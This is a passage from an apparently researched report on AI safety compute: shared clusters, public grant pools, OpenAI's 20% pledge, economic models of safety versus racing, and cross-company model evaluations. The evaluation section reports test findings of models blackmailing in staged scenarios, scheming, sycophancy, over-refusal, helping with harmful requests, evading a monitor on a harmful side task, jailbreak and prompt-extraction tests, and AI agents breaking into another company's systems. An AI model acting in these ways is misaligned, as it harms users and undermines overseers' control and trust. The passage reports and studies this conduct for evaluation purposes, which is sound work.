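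Users of a cluster can also threaten a harsher punishment than fleets on the high seas can, because they can lock a cheat out. A developer that expects to receive nothing after a breach will keep to the agreement if its discount factor is at least (*n* − 1)²/(*n* + 1)², which is only 0.25 for three users. But the other two users would benefit from a lockout. At *c* = 2 they would receive 8 each instead of 5.33, so they have a reason to accuse an innocent partner. This is a good argument for having a manager who does not use the cluster decide whether to lock a user out.

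### Public and donated pools

Governments and companies already run pools of computing power and credits, some for safety research. The pools described here mostly serve universities, non-profits and smaller firms, so they provide evidence about how people ration and pay for shared compute, but only indirect evidence about rival developers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and Amazon's cloud business AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that total funding later reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Other backers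 include Anthropic and Microsoft.

Applicants compete for access. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, academic institutions, non-profits and companies may submit a short statement, followed by a full proposal if they are shortlisted. The institute decides case by case how much computing credit a project needs, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, fewer than 8%. The institute at first promised another round for the summer of 2026. Its page *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

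A fund of this kind refills only when its donors contribute again. The chips behind a computing credit are available again once a job ends, but the credit is spent, so donated credits are more like a depleting stock than a cluster is. A longer commitment helps, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA's promise in October 2026 to give British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years. The compute is for studying the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of it is for the wider research community, and the rest supports work at three named institutions.

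The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation and supports AI research in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR's capacity in 2024 was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that developers use to train models. Companies have also contributed computing time. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes a gift of one million H100 hours.

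Researchers apply to NAIRR with a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly round, and a committee with a member from every provider then matches the successful ones to machines (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, but a project that needed more than a machine had available got only part of its request or moved to another machine. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog, reports that the pilot had served about 900 teams by September 2026. It also reports a $35 million award for a permanent operations centre. The pilot had been short of staff as well as chips, with no dedicated operations team or support desk.

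Britain's public cluster, the AI Research Resource, uses quotas that expire, which suits compute because unused chip time cannot be stored. For larger projects, the UK government offers between 50,000 and 150,000 chip-hours, which a team must use within six months. That is enough to keep about 11 to 34 chips running continuously over that period.

Developers also give credits directly to outside researchers. Google's cloud research credits go up to $5,000 for academics and $1,000 for doctoral students, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026), and they are not reserved for safety. The Alignment Project makes much larger grants, of up to £1 million, and can also offer safety researchers credits for cloud computing and for using companies' models.

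### Overuse, or too little to use

Demand often exceeds supply in public compute pools. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that Australian researchers requested nearly three times the hours available in one national competition. This does not show overuse in the model's sense, where too many jobs run and delay one another, because administrators turned away the excess requests before the jobs could run. Requests are also a poor measure of need, since the hours are free and applicants who expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for more.

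Canada's figures are more informative because they cover a large expansion. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) allocates time on ordinary processors each year to researchers in all fields. From 2016 to 2024 it met between 40% and 58% of the demand. In 2025 capacity tripled, requests rose by about 10%, and the share it met rose from 43% to 84%. Better rationing could not have produced that increase, so the shortage was one of supply. However, these processors are not AI chips, and safety researchers' demand may grow faster.

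Developers have an incentive to build too little capacity even when use is well managed. In the earlier example of three developers with *c* = 2, expanding the cluster to raise *A* from 10 to 11 is worth 1.06 to each developer and 3.19 to all three if they choose their use separately. If the expansion costs 2, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would profit. With an ideal quota, the expansion is worth more, 1.42 to each and 4.25 to all three, but each developer's share is still less than 2, so each still waits for the others to buy it.

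### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety was for a pool inside a single company. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that share.

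OpenAI allocated its compute in quarterly budgets, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it might have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general over several years, which is even harder to check.

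The wording also fixed the amount in July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, for example, a fifth of its starting compute is 10% of its total after one year and 2.5% after three.

The four years end in July 2027, and it remains unclear whether OpenAI will meet the pledge in some other form. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the company has closed most of its safety teams. In August 2026, however, OpenAI said that a monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever the system covers, and that it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead applies to only some of OpenAI's work and is separate from the pledge, which was for a share of all the compute the company had secured by 2023.

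OpenAI's managers fully controlled who used the chips, so competing users' separate choices cannot explain the shortage. The managers had other uses for the chips, and still do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an April 2026 interview (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company would not have enough compute even for its top two product priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Together with the waiting lists at public pools, this suggests that safety researchers' main problem is too little compute, and that developers would face overuse of a shared cluster only after building one.

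### Whether a pool frees compute for capability work

A shared pool might supply compute for safety work that developers would have done anyway. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety, and a pool then gives it 6 more for safety work. If the developer keeps using 10 of its own units, it does 16 units of safety work. If it cuts its own contribution to 4, it still does 10 units of safety work and frees 6 to make its models more capable. In this way, a developer can cancel out any gift smaller than the amount it already uses for safety.

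*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, an unreviewed paper, makes a broader version of the objection. In its model, companies that share compute, data and designs all release a powerful system sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The paper proposes an intermediary that arranges the sharing, charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up, and spends the money on safety research. This works only if the research does not make models more capable. Otherwise, arranging more deals can make matters worse. A cluster reserved for safety work would directly cause less of this speed-up, but it could still contribute by freeing companies' budgets for other work.

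The objection can hold even if some safety compute comes from somewhere other than capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra safety compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety early lowers that chance to 51%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered it by less than one further percentage point. The probabilities depend on how Gan calibrates the model, and it has only one company, but the results suggest that a pool could help without slowing anyone down, as long as total safety work rises.

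Developers that draw on a pool could therefore promise to maintain their own safety spending, but others would need a way to check, which the 20% pledge lacked. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing jobs and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. They designed this to verify a slowdown, and concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. With further safeguards, they think the error could be limited to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, it equals the entire diversion in the illustration. The logs would reveal a developer that moved a large safety budget into capability work, but might miss one that received a small amount of compute from the pool and moved the same amount of its own from safety to capability work.

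Pools for outside researchers avoid most of this problem, because a university group usually has no frontier model to use the freed chips on. The remaining risk is that developers who donate to these pools could do less safety research of their own.

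## What a higher price of compute does to safety spending

A shared pool gives developers more compute for safety. Without one, each developer buys its own chips, and a higher price raises the cost of two kinds of work. One is making models safe, which developers tend to underfund. The other is making models more capable to beat competitors, which they do too much of because each gain comes partly at a competitor's expense. Similarly, making effort more expensive reduces overfishing but can worsen underinvestment in research. More expensive compute could therefore make a disaster either less or more likely.

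### A contest with a shared risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Each developer buys *x* units of compute for safety and *y* units for performance, all at the same price *r*. These produce

*p* = *By*^*β* and *s* = *Ax*^*α* / *p*^*θ*,

where *p* is the developer's performance and *s* its safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the compute is. One percent more compute for performance raises performance by about *β* percent, and one percent more compute for safety raises safety by about *α* percent. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe, since one percent more performance lowers safety by about *θ* percent. It can be negative if customers will only buy a product that is both capable and safe, as with self-driving cars.

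A developer's safety, *s*, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. If *s* is 9, the odds are nine to one, which is a probability of *s*/(1 + *s*), or 90%. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the probability *σ* that none occurs is the product of the developers' probabilities. If two developers each have *s* = 9, the chance of avoiding disaster is 81%.

A developer's chance of winning the contest, *q*, is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each developer *d*, whoever causes it. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

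*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

A developer pays for all of its own safety work, but every developer benefits from the lower risk. Better performance, by contrast, raises a developer's own chance of winning and lowers the others'. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on the same model, gives a simple example in which a risky action triples a developer's payoff but brings a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both of two developers play safe, each receives 1. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. Both therefore take the risk, and each expects 0.75.

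### When dearer compute reduces the risk

Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*.

To see why, suppose a higher price leads every developer to halve the compute it buys for both safety and performance. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety shows that *s* is multiplied by 2^(*θβ* − *α*). When *θβ* exceeds *α*, the less capable models are so much easier to make safe that safety improves even with half the safety compute. When *θβ* is smaller than *α*, the loss of safety compute outweighs this effect and safety falls.

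Developers may not cut both purchases by exactly half, so the full calculation has to let them rebalance. As an illustration, take two identical developers with *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, which means that a disaster costs them the prize and nothing more. The threshold for *θ* is then 1. Setting the marginal benefit of each purchase equal to its price gives

*rx* = *σ*/(4(1 + *s*)) and *ry* = (*σ*/8)(1 − 2*θ*/(1 + *s*)).

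The table shows the effect of doubling the price of compute. In each row, *A* is set so that the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 81%.

| *θ* | Compute for safety | Compute for performance | Safety's share of compute | Money spent on safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −46% | −52% | 18% → 20% | +9% | 81% → 79% |
| 1 | −50% | −50% | 20% → 20% | unchanged | 81% → 81% |
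| 1.5 | −53% | −47% | 22% → 20% | −7% | 81% → 83% |

Developers buy less compute for safety in every row. Where *θ* is 1.5, they cut safety compute by more than performance compute and spend less money on safety, but still end up safer. Where *θ* is 0.5, they spend more money on safety and give it a larger share of their compute, but the chance of disaster rises.

The share moves this way because dividing the first equation by the second gives *x*/*y* = 2/(1 + *s* − 2*θ*), which falls as *s* rises. When a disaster is less likely, further safety work adds less to a developer's expected prize, so the developer puts relatively more into performance. A developer's safety budget, or the share of its compute that goes to safety, may therefore be a poor guide to whether a price change has made its models safer.

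In the same example, doubling the price of compute changes the gain from cooperation only slightly. Since the prize is fixed, performance only decides who wins it. Together, the two developers would do best to produce hardly any performance, which makes safety nearly perfect at almost no cost, and to share a prize they are almost sure to get. Their joint payoff is then close to 1 at any price. When they choose separately with *θ* = 0.5, doubling the price lowers their combined payoff from 0.59 to 0.57, so the gain from cooperation rises from 0.41 to 0.43. With *θ* = 1.5, the gain falls from 0.37 to 0.36. The changes are small because developers buy about half as much when the price doubles, so their total spending hardly changes.

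That joint optimum is a little absurd, since the two AI companies would agree to build almost nothing. It follows from the assumption that the winner gains no more from a better system than from a worse one. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake.

Their results are also less certain than the algebra makes them look. The model has no general formula for its solution, so they computed equilibria for a range of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested. They describe these claims as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical results. The power laws also have more support for performance than for safety, because many experiments have found that performance scales with compute in this way and far fewer have measured how safety scales. One study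 they cite found that helpfulness and harmlessness scaled similarly with language model size, which they take as an example of a case where cheaper compute might be good for safety.

### Cheaper safety work

A shared safety resource would affect this model differently from a change in *r*. A published method that makes safety work more productive raises *A*, while a pool reserved for safety lowers the price of safety compute alone. According to *Safety and performance with competing managers*, raising *A* increases both safety and performance, because developers use part of what they save on safety to compete harder. Raising *B*, the productivity of performance compute, increases performance and leaves safety unchanged when *θ* is zero. A developer that put its savings into safety would help its competitor as much as itself, and would fall behind if the competitor spent its own savings on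 performance.

For example, suppose the two developers from the illustration are unchanged except that *θ* is 0, and a shared method doubles *A*. If they kept buying the same amount of safety compute, the chance of disaster would fall from 19% to 10%. Instead they buy 32% less compute for safety and 8% more for performance, and the chance of disaster falls only to 12%. They keep most of the safety benefit but divert some of it into the race, and the same objection applies to a shared pool.

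### Subsidising one developer

A government or a cloud company could also charge developers different prices, as cloud companies already do through partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Jensen and colleagues find that if a disaster harms the developers themselves, a large enough compute subsidy to just one of them can make a disaster as unlikely as desired. The subsidised developer is then almost sure to win, so it no longer has to concentrate on performance and can spend heavily on safety.

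Unless *θ* is low, a small subsidy for one developer's compute makes a disaster more likely, for much the same reason that a general price cut does. Only larger subsidies reverse this effect. A government that could afford only a small subsidy might therefore do better not to offer one.

The best recipient of a subsidy also depends on *θ*. Jensen and colleagues consider a case in which one developer is twice as productive at performance as the other, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price. When *θ* is moderately high, it is best to help the more productive developer, because a bigger lead relieves it of some competitive pressure. When *θ* is very high, neither developer should get the subsidy. When *θ* is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but widening the gap between them can lead the weaker one to invest less. In that case, it is better to help the weaker developer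 if any developer can cause a disaster.

A subsidy to the more safety-conscious developer may not be the safest choice, depending on what makes that developer safety-conscious. In one version, the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster. Subsidising the developer that thinks safety is hard is then better than giving the same subsidy to its competitor if the disagreement is large enough, but it can be worse if the disagreement is modest.

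In another version, one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than the other. For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the *less* concerned developer. That developer responds strongly to competition, so it spends more on safety when it is ahead, while the concerned developer does not cut its safety work much when it falls behind. Subsidising the concerned developer would instead lead the other to cut back on safety, perhaps by more than the concerned developer's extra safety work could offset. This result assumes that each developer cares about safety only because it affects its own payoff, and a company that cared purely about safety would behave differently.

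### More competitors

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer can buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Safety makes what the paper calls doom less likely but delays AGI.

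If the industry's total resources stay fixed but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This resembles the fishery, where overfishing gets worse as the number of fleets grows. But here total effort stays the same, and the extra competitors do harm by shifting more of it from safety to speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level, and a negative one above it. Firms race even when the expected value is negative, and an invented example shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, doom costs every firm 300, and any AGI has a 30% chance of causing doom. Building AGI then has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, so a firm on its own would not build it. But if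 a competitor will build AGI anyway, staying out has an expected value of −90. Winning is 70 better than losing, so the firm races.

The loss of 90 does not affect that comparison because the firm suffers it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the timing of deployment, and the loss cancels out in a similar way, so even a very large catastrophe does not deter the race in equilibrium. The loss does not fully cancel in the model of Jensen and colleagues, where a developer can lower the shared risk through its own safety work and has more reason to do so the worse the disaster would be.

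Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, but it lowers the probability of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that firms with few competitors can use the extra resources to work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of only taxing or restricting compute.

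Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary firms' resources rather than the price of compute, but a higher price leaves a firm on a fixed budget with fewer resources. If price is read this way, a rise always slows the race, but it makes AGI more dangerous when few firms compete and less dangerous when many do. The number of firms at which the effect on danger reverses presumably depends on how likely and how bad the firms think doom is, and there is no reliable estimate of either.

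If one firm in the AGI race can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government project that put safety first could influence private firms in a similar way. In a fishery, by contrast, outsiders respond to restraint by fishing more, so credible partial agreements look more promising among AI developers than among fishers. A firm that wants to be held to a slower pace may also welcome regulation that holds everyone to it. Bueno de Mesquita offers this as one explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

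### Taking the compute from customers

Developers can also take compute for safety work from their customers, as in Gan's model of a single company. In that model, a regulator decides how the company divides its compute, and nobody pays for compute. More safety work means worse service for customers, either because they have less compute now or because they wait longer for better models.

The calibration uses Gan's own assumptions for the starting shares of compute, with 50% in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Installed compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from a system that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the starting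 safety share, half of the learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, for example from studying models in use. Learning from dedicated compute has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% raises total learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator may reduce the value of the services customers receive over the 18 months by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth. If the shares of compute stay constant and customers bear the whole loss, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Putting more compute into safety early lowers it to the 51% mentioned earlier. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting early works better because safety knowledge protects against all later danger, and because customers lose less while the company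 has little compute and weaker models.

Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute customers can use after the race. Slowing capability research delays the point when its compute becomes free for other uses. If customers could use all of that compute immediately, their share would jump to 95%, so they would lose a lot from the delay, and taking safety compute from them now would cause a smaller loss. If they could never use more than 45%, taking it from capability research would cause the smaller loss. The losses per unit of risk removed are equal when customers' later share is 63.5%. That figure rises with the service budget, because customers lose more from each further cut when they have less compute left. Once the budget passes about 30%, slowing capability research causes the smaller loss at the margin, however much compute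 customers can use later.

The answer depends on the starting shares. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the cheaper source even with a budget of 11.5%. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's financial statements imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But this includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan also cites an Anthropic figure that safety used about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026.

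The calculated risks do not forecast what a competitive industry would do, because the model assumes a company with no aims of its own, a regulator that can see and enforce every use of compute, and competitors that never react and are represented by a 12-month limit on delay. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, although letting it continue barely changes the 63.5% threshold. If the regulator has to fix the shares in advance, not knowing how productive safety research will be adds little risk. Not knowing whether safety research also makes models more capable adds considerably more, up to 5.9 percentage points in the baseline case. Gan applies the same approach to competing laboratories in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

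### Whether costlier effort cuts safety or the race first

The models give different results because they let different things vary. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a higher price cuts both safety work and racing, by roughly half each in the illustration. Safety work falls slightly less than racing when *θ* is below its threshold. It falls slightly more when *θ* is above the threshold, which, oddly, is exactly when the higher price reduces the danger.

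In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, tighter resources always slow the race, and the number of competitors determines whether the resulting AGI is safer. In Gan's model, as the loss from cutting customer services grows, the regulator eventually cuts racing instead, but never safety, because its only aim is to reduce risk. A company dividing its own resources would not have that aim, and might cut safety work before it cut services to paying customers. Neither of the competitive models can show this because they leave customers out.

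So there is no general safety reason to raise or lower the price of compute. The most direct policy is to lower the price of safety work relative to the price of competing. Developers would still spend part of the saving on competing, as the example of a better shared method showed.

### Data that could test the models

These results are theoretical, but researchers could begin to measure the parameter that matters most for a uniform price rise. They could train models of several sizes, apply the same safety methods with different amounts of compute, and record how often each model fails. This would give rough values for *α*, *β* and *θ*. The failures would have to be ones that researchers can observe safely and often, such as helping with a dangerous request, and catastrophic failures may not follow the same pattern.

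To learn how developers respond to the price of compute, researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used for safety, capability research and serving customers before and after a price change. A rise in the market price of chips would be hard to interpret, because it often reflects growing demand for AI, which also makes winning more valuable. A discount that one developer gains or loses for unrelated reasons would be better evidence. Researchers would also need to measure how safe the resulting models are, because safety budgets and safety move in opposite directions in the illustration.

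Testing the effect of competition would require records of how existing developers changed their safety share when a new competitor entered. Few competitors have entered at the frontier, and each entry coincided with changes in technology and regulation that might also explain a change in safety share. Gan's question is easier to study one company at a time. OpenAI presumably took the compute for its new monitoring system from some other use, and its internal records would show whether that compute had been serving customers or supporting capability research.

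## Evaluation know-how: OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Compute for safety work is of little use to a developer that does not know what to test for. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their knowledge of what to test for by running their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

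### The exchange

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared the results with those of its own four. The models o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, but a user can turn it off.

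All six models were already on the market, and each company tested the other's through the public API, the interface that outside programmers use, so neither had to share anything unreleased. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the behavior of the models themselves, which might differ from what users see in ChatGPT or the Claude app.

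Anthropic looked mainly for harmful actions a model might take given the chance. In its largest test, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4 played the part of users and invented unusual situations. Another copy of Claude scored the resulting conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than they had expected, usually after a simple, direct request. On most of these tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better, although it refused too cautiously in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users or praising them too much.

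o3 did less well on other tests. In staged scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic also ran a second agent 50 times on each model and let it decide what to probe. On that test, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse.

OpenAI's tests covered more familiar topics, including *jailbreaks* and *scheming*. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Scheming here means acting against the user's or developer's wishes, or lying about it afterwards.

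| OpenAI's test | What the models faced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Attempts to extract it from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Factual questions | Questions about people and general facts, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones |
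| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models hardly differed overall |

Both companies warned against using these results to rank the models. Each knew its own models better and had more access to them, and each had written its tests with those models in mind.

### What each company learned

OpenAI's list of lessons mostly confirms what it already knew. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models robust, as OpenAI had, and the weaknesses it found generally matched problems that OpenAI was already working on. Anthropic's more novel contribution was to test for a wider range of situations, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and the effusive spiritual talk that some models drift into during very long conversations. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests gave them new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction-following,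 but they do not name a specific failure that Anthropic's tests had missed.

The most concrete discoveries were faults in the tests. OpenAI used an automatic grader to judge whether a model had resisted a jailbreak, and it often marked a model down for redirecting a request to something harmless instead of refusing outright. The grader made this mistake with every model but more often with Claude, and OpenAI found the pattern only by reading many answers by hand.

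Anthropic's tools, by contrast, favored Claude. They required models to write tool commands as ordinary text, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with the interface that o3-pro required. In a test of whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model could use Anthropic's tools.

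A developer that tests only its own models is unlikely to notice such faults. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. Sharing a test therefore improves it, but the second developer has to put some effort into adapting it before the results mean much.

The companies disagreed about how much effort the testing took. OpenAI found the evaluations "overall straightforward to run" and wanted standard tools to make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues thought that close coordination took a lot of logistical work and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They preferred publishing the test materials, because a company does that once and anyone can then use them.

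The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange by early December 2026. Instead, they have turned to outside evaluators, which can test several developers' models with the same staff and methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran such a pilot in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Anthropic had not been able to use raw reasoning when it tested OpenAI's models.

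### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further and bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

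The arrangement with METR comes closer to the promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had desks, company laptops and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

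Even at the top tier, Anthropic generally withholds the architecture of its models, because METR's staff may also work with other developers and could leak it. The six evaluators also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules are partly meant to prevent an evaluator that serves several competing developers from carrying useful knowledge from one to another.

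A separate assessment at Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and concluded that development was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was still free to publish judgements that the company might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought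 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has moved more slowly and granted less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject of its first assessment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
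| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of the technical material assessors can see, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But the assessors can't look around as freely as an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four firms seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages.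 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Staff may also hesitate to help the assessors. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

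The right to describe what they could not see is perhaps the most useful thing the evaluators have won, because it at least lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also decline to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee. Apollo may then publish the finding only if it can establish it independently, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined.

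### Methods last longer than test items

An evaluation consists of a method and a set of items, which are the particular questions and tasks. The method is know-how, such as how to stage a situation in which a model would benefit from lying, or how to have one AI question another for hours. Methods are non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Items are also non-rival at any one moment, but they become less useful with use.

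A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 and that developers widely used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the set was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions.

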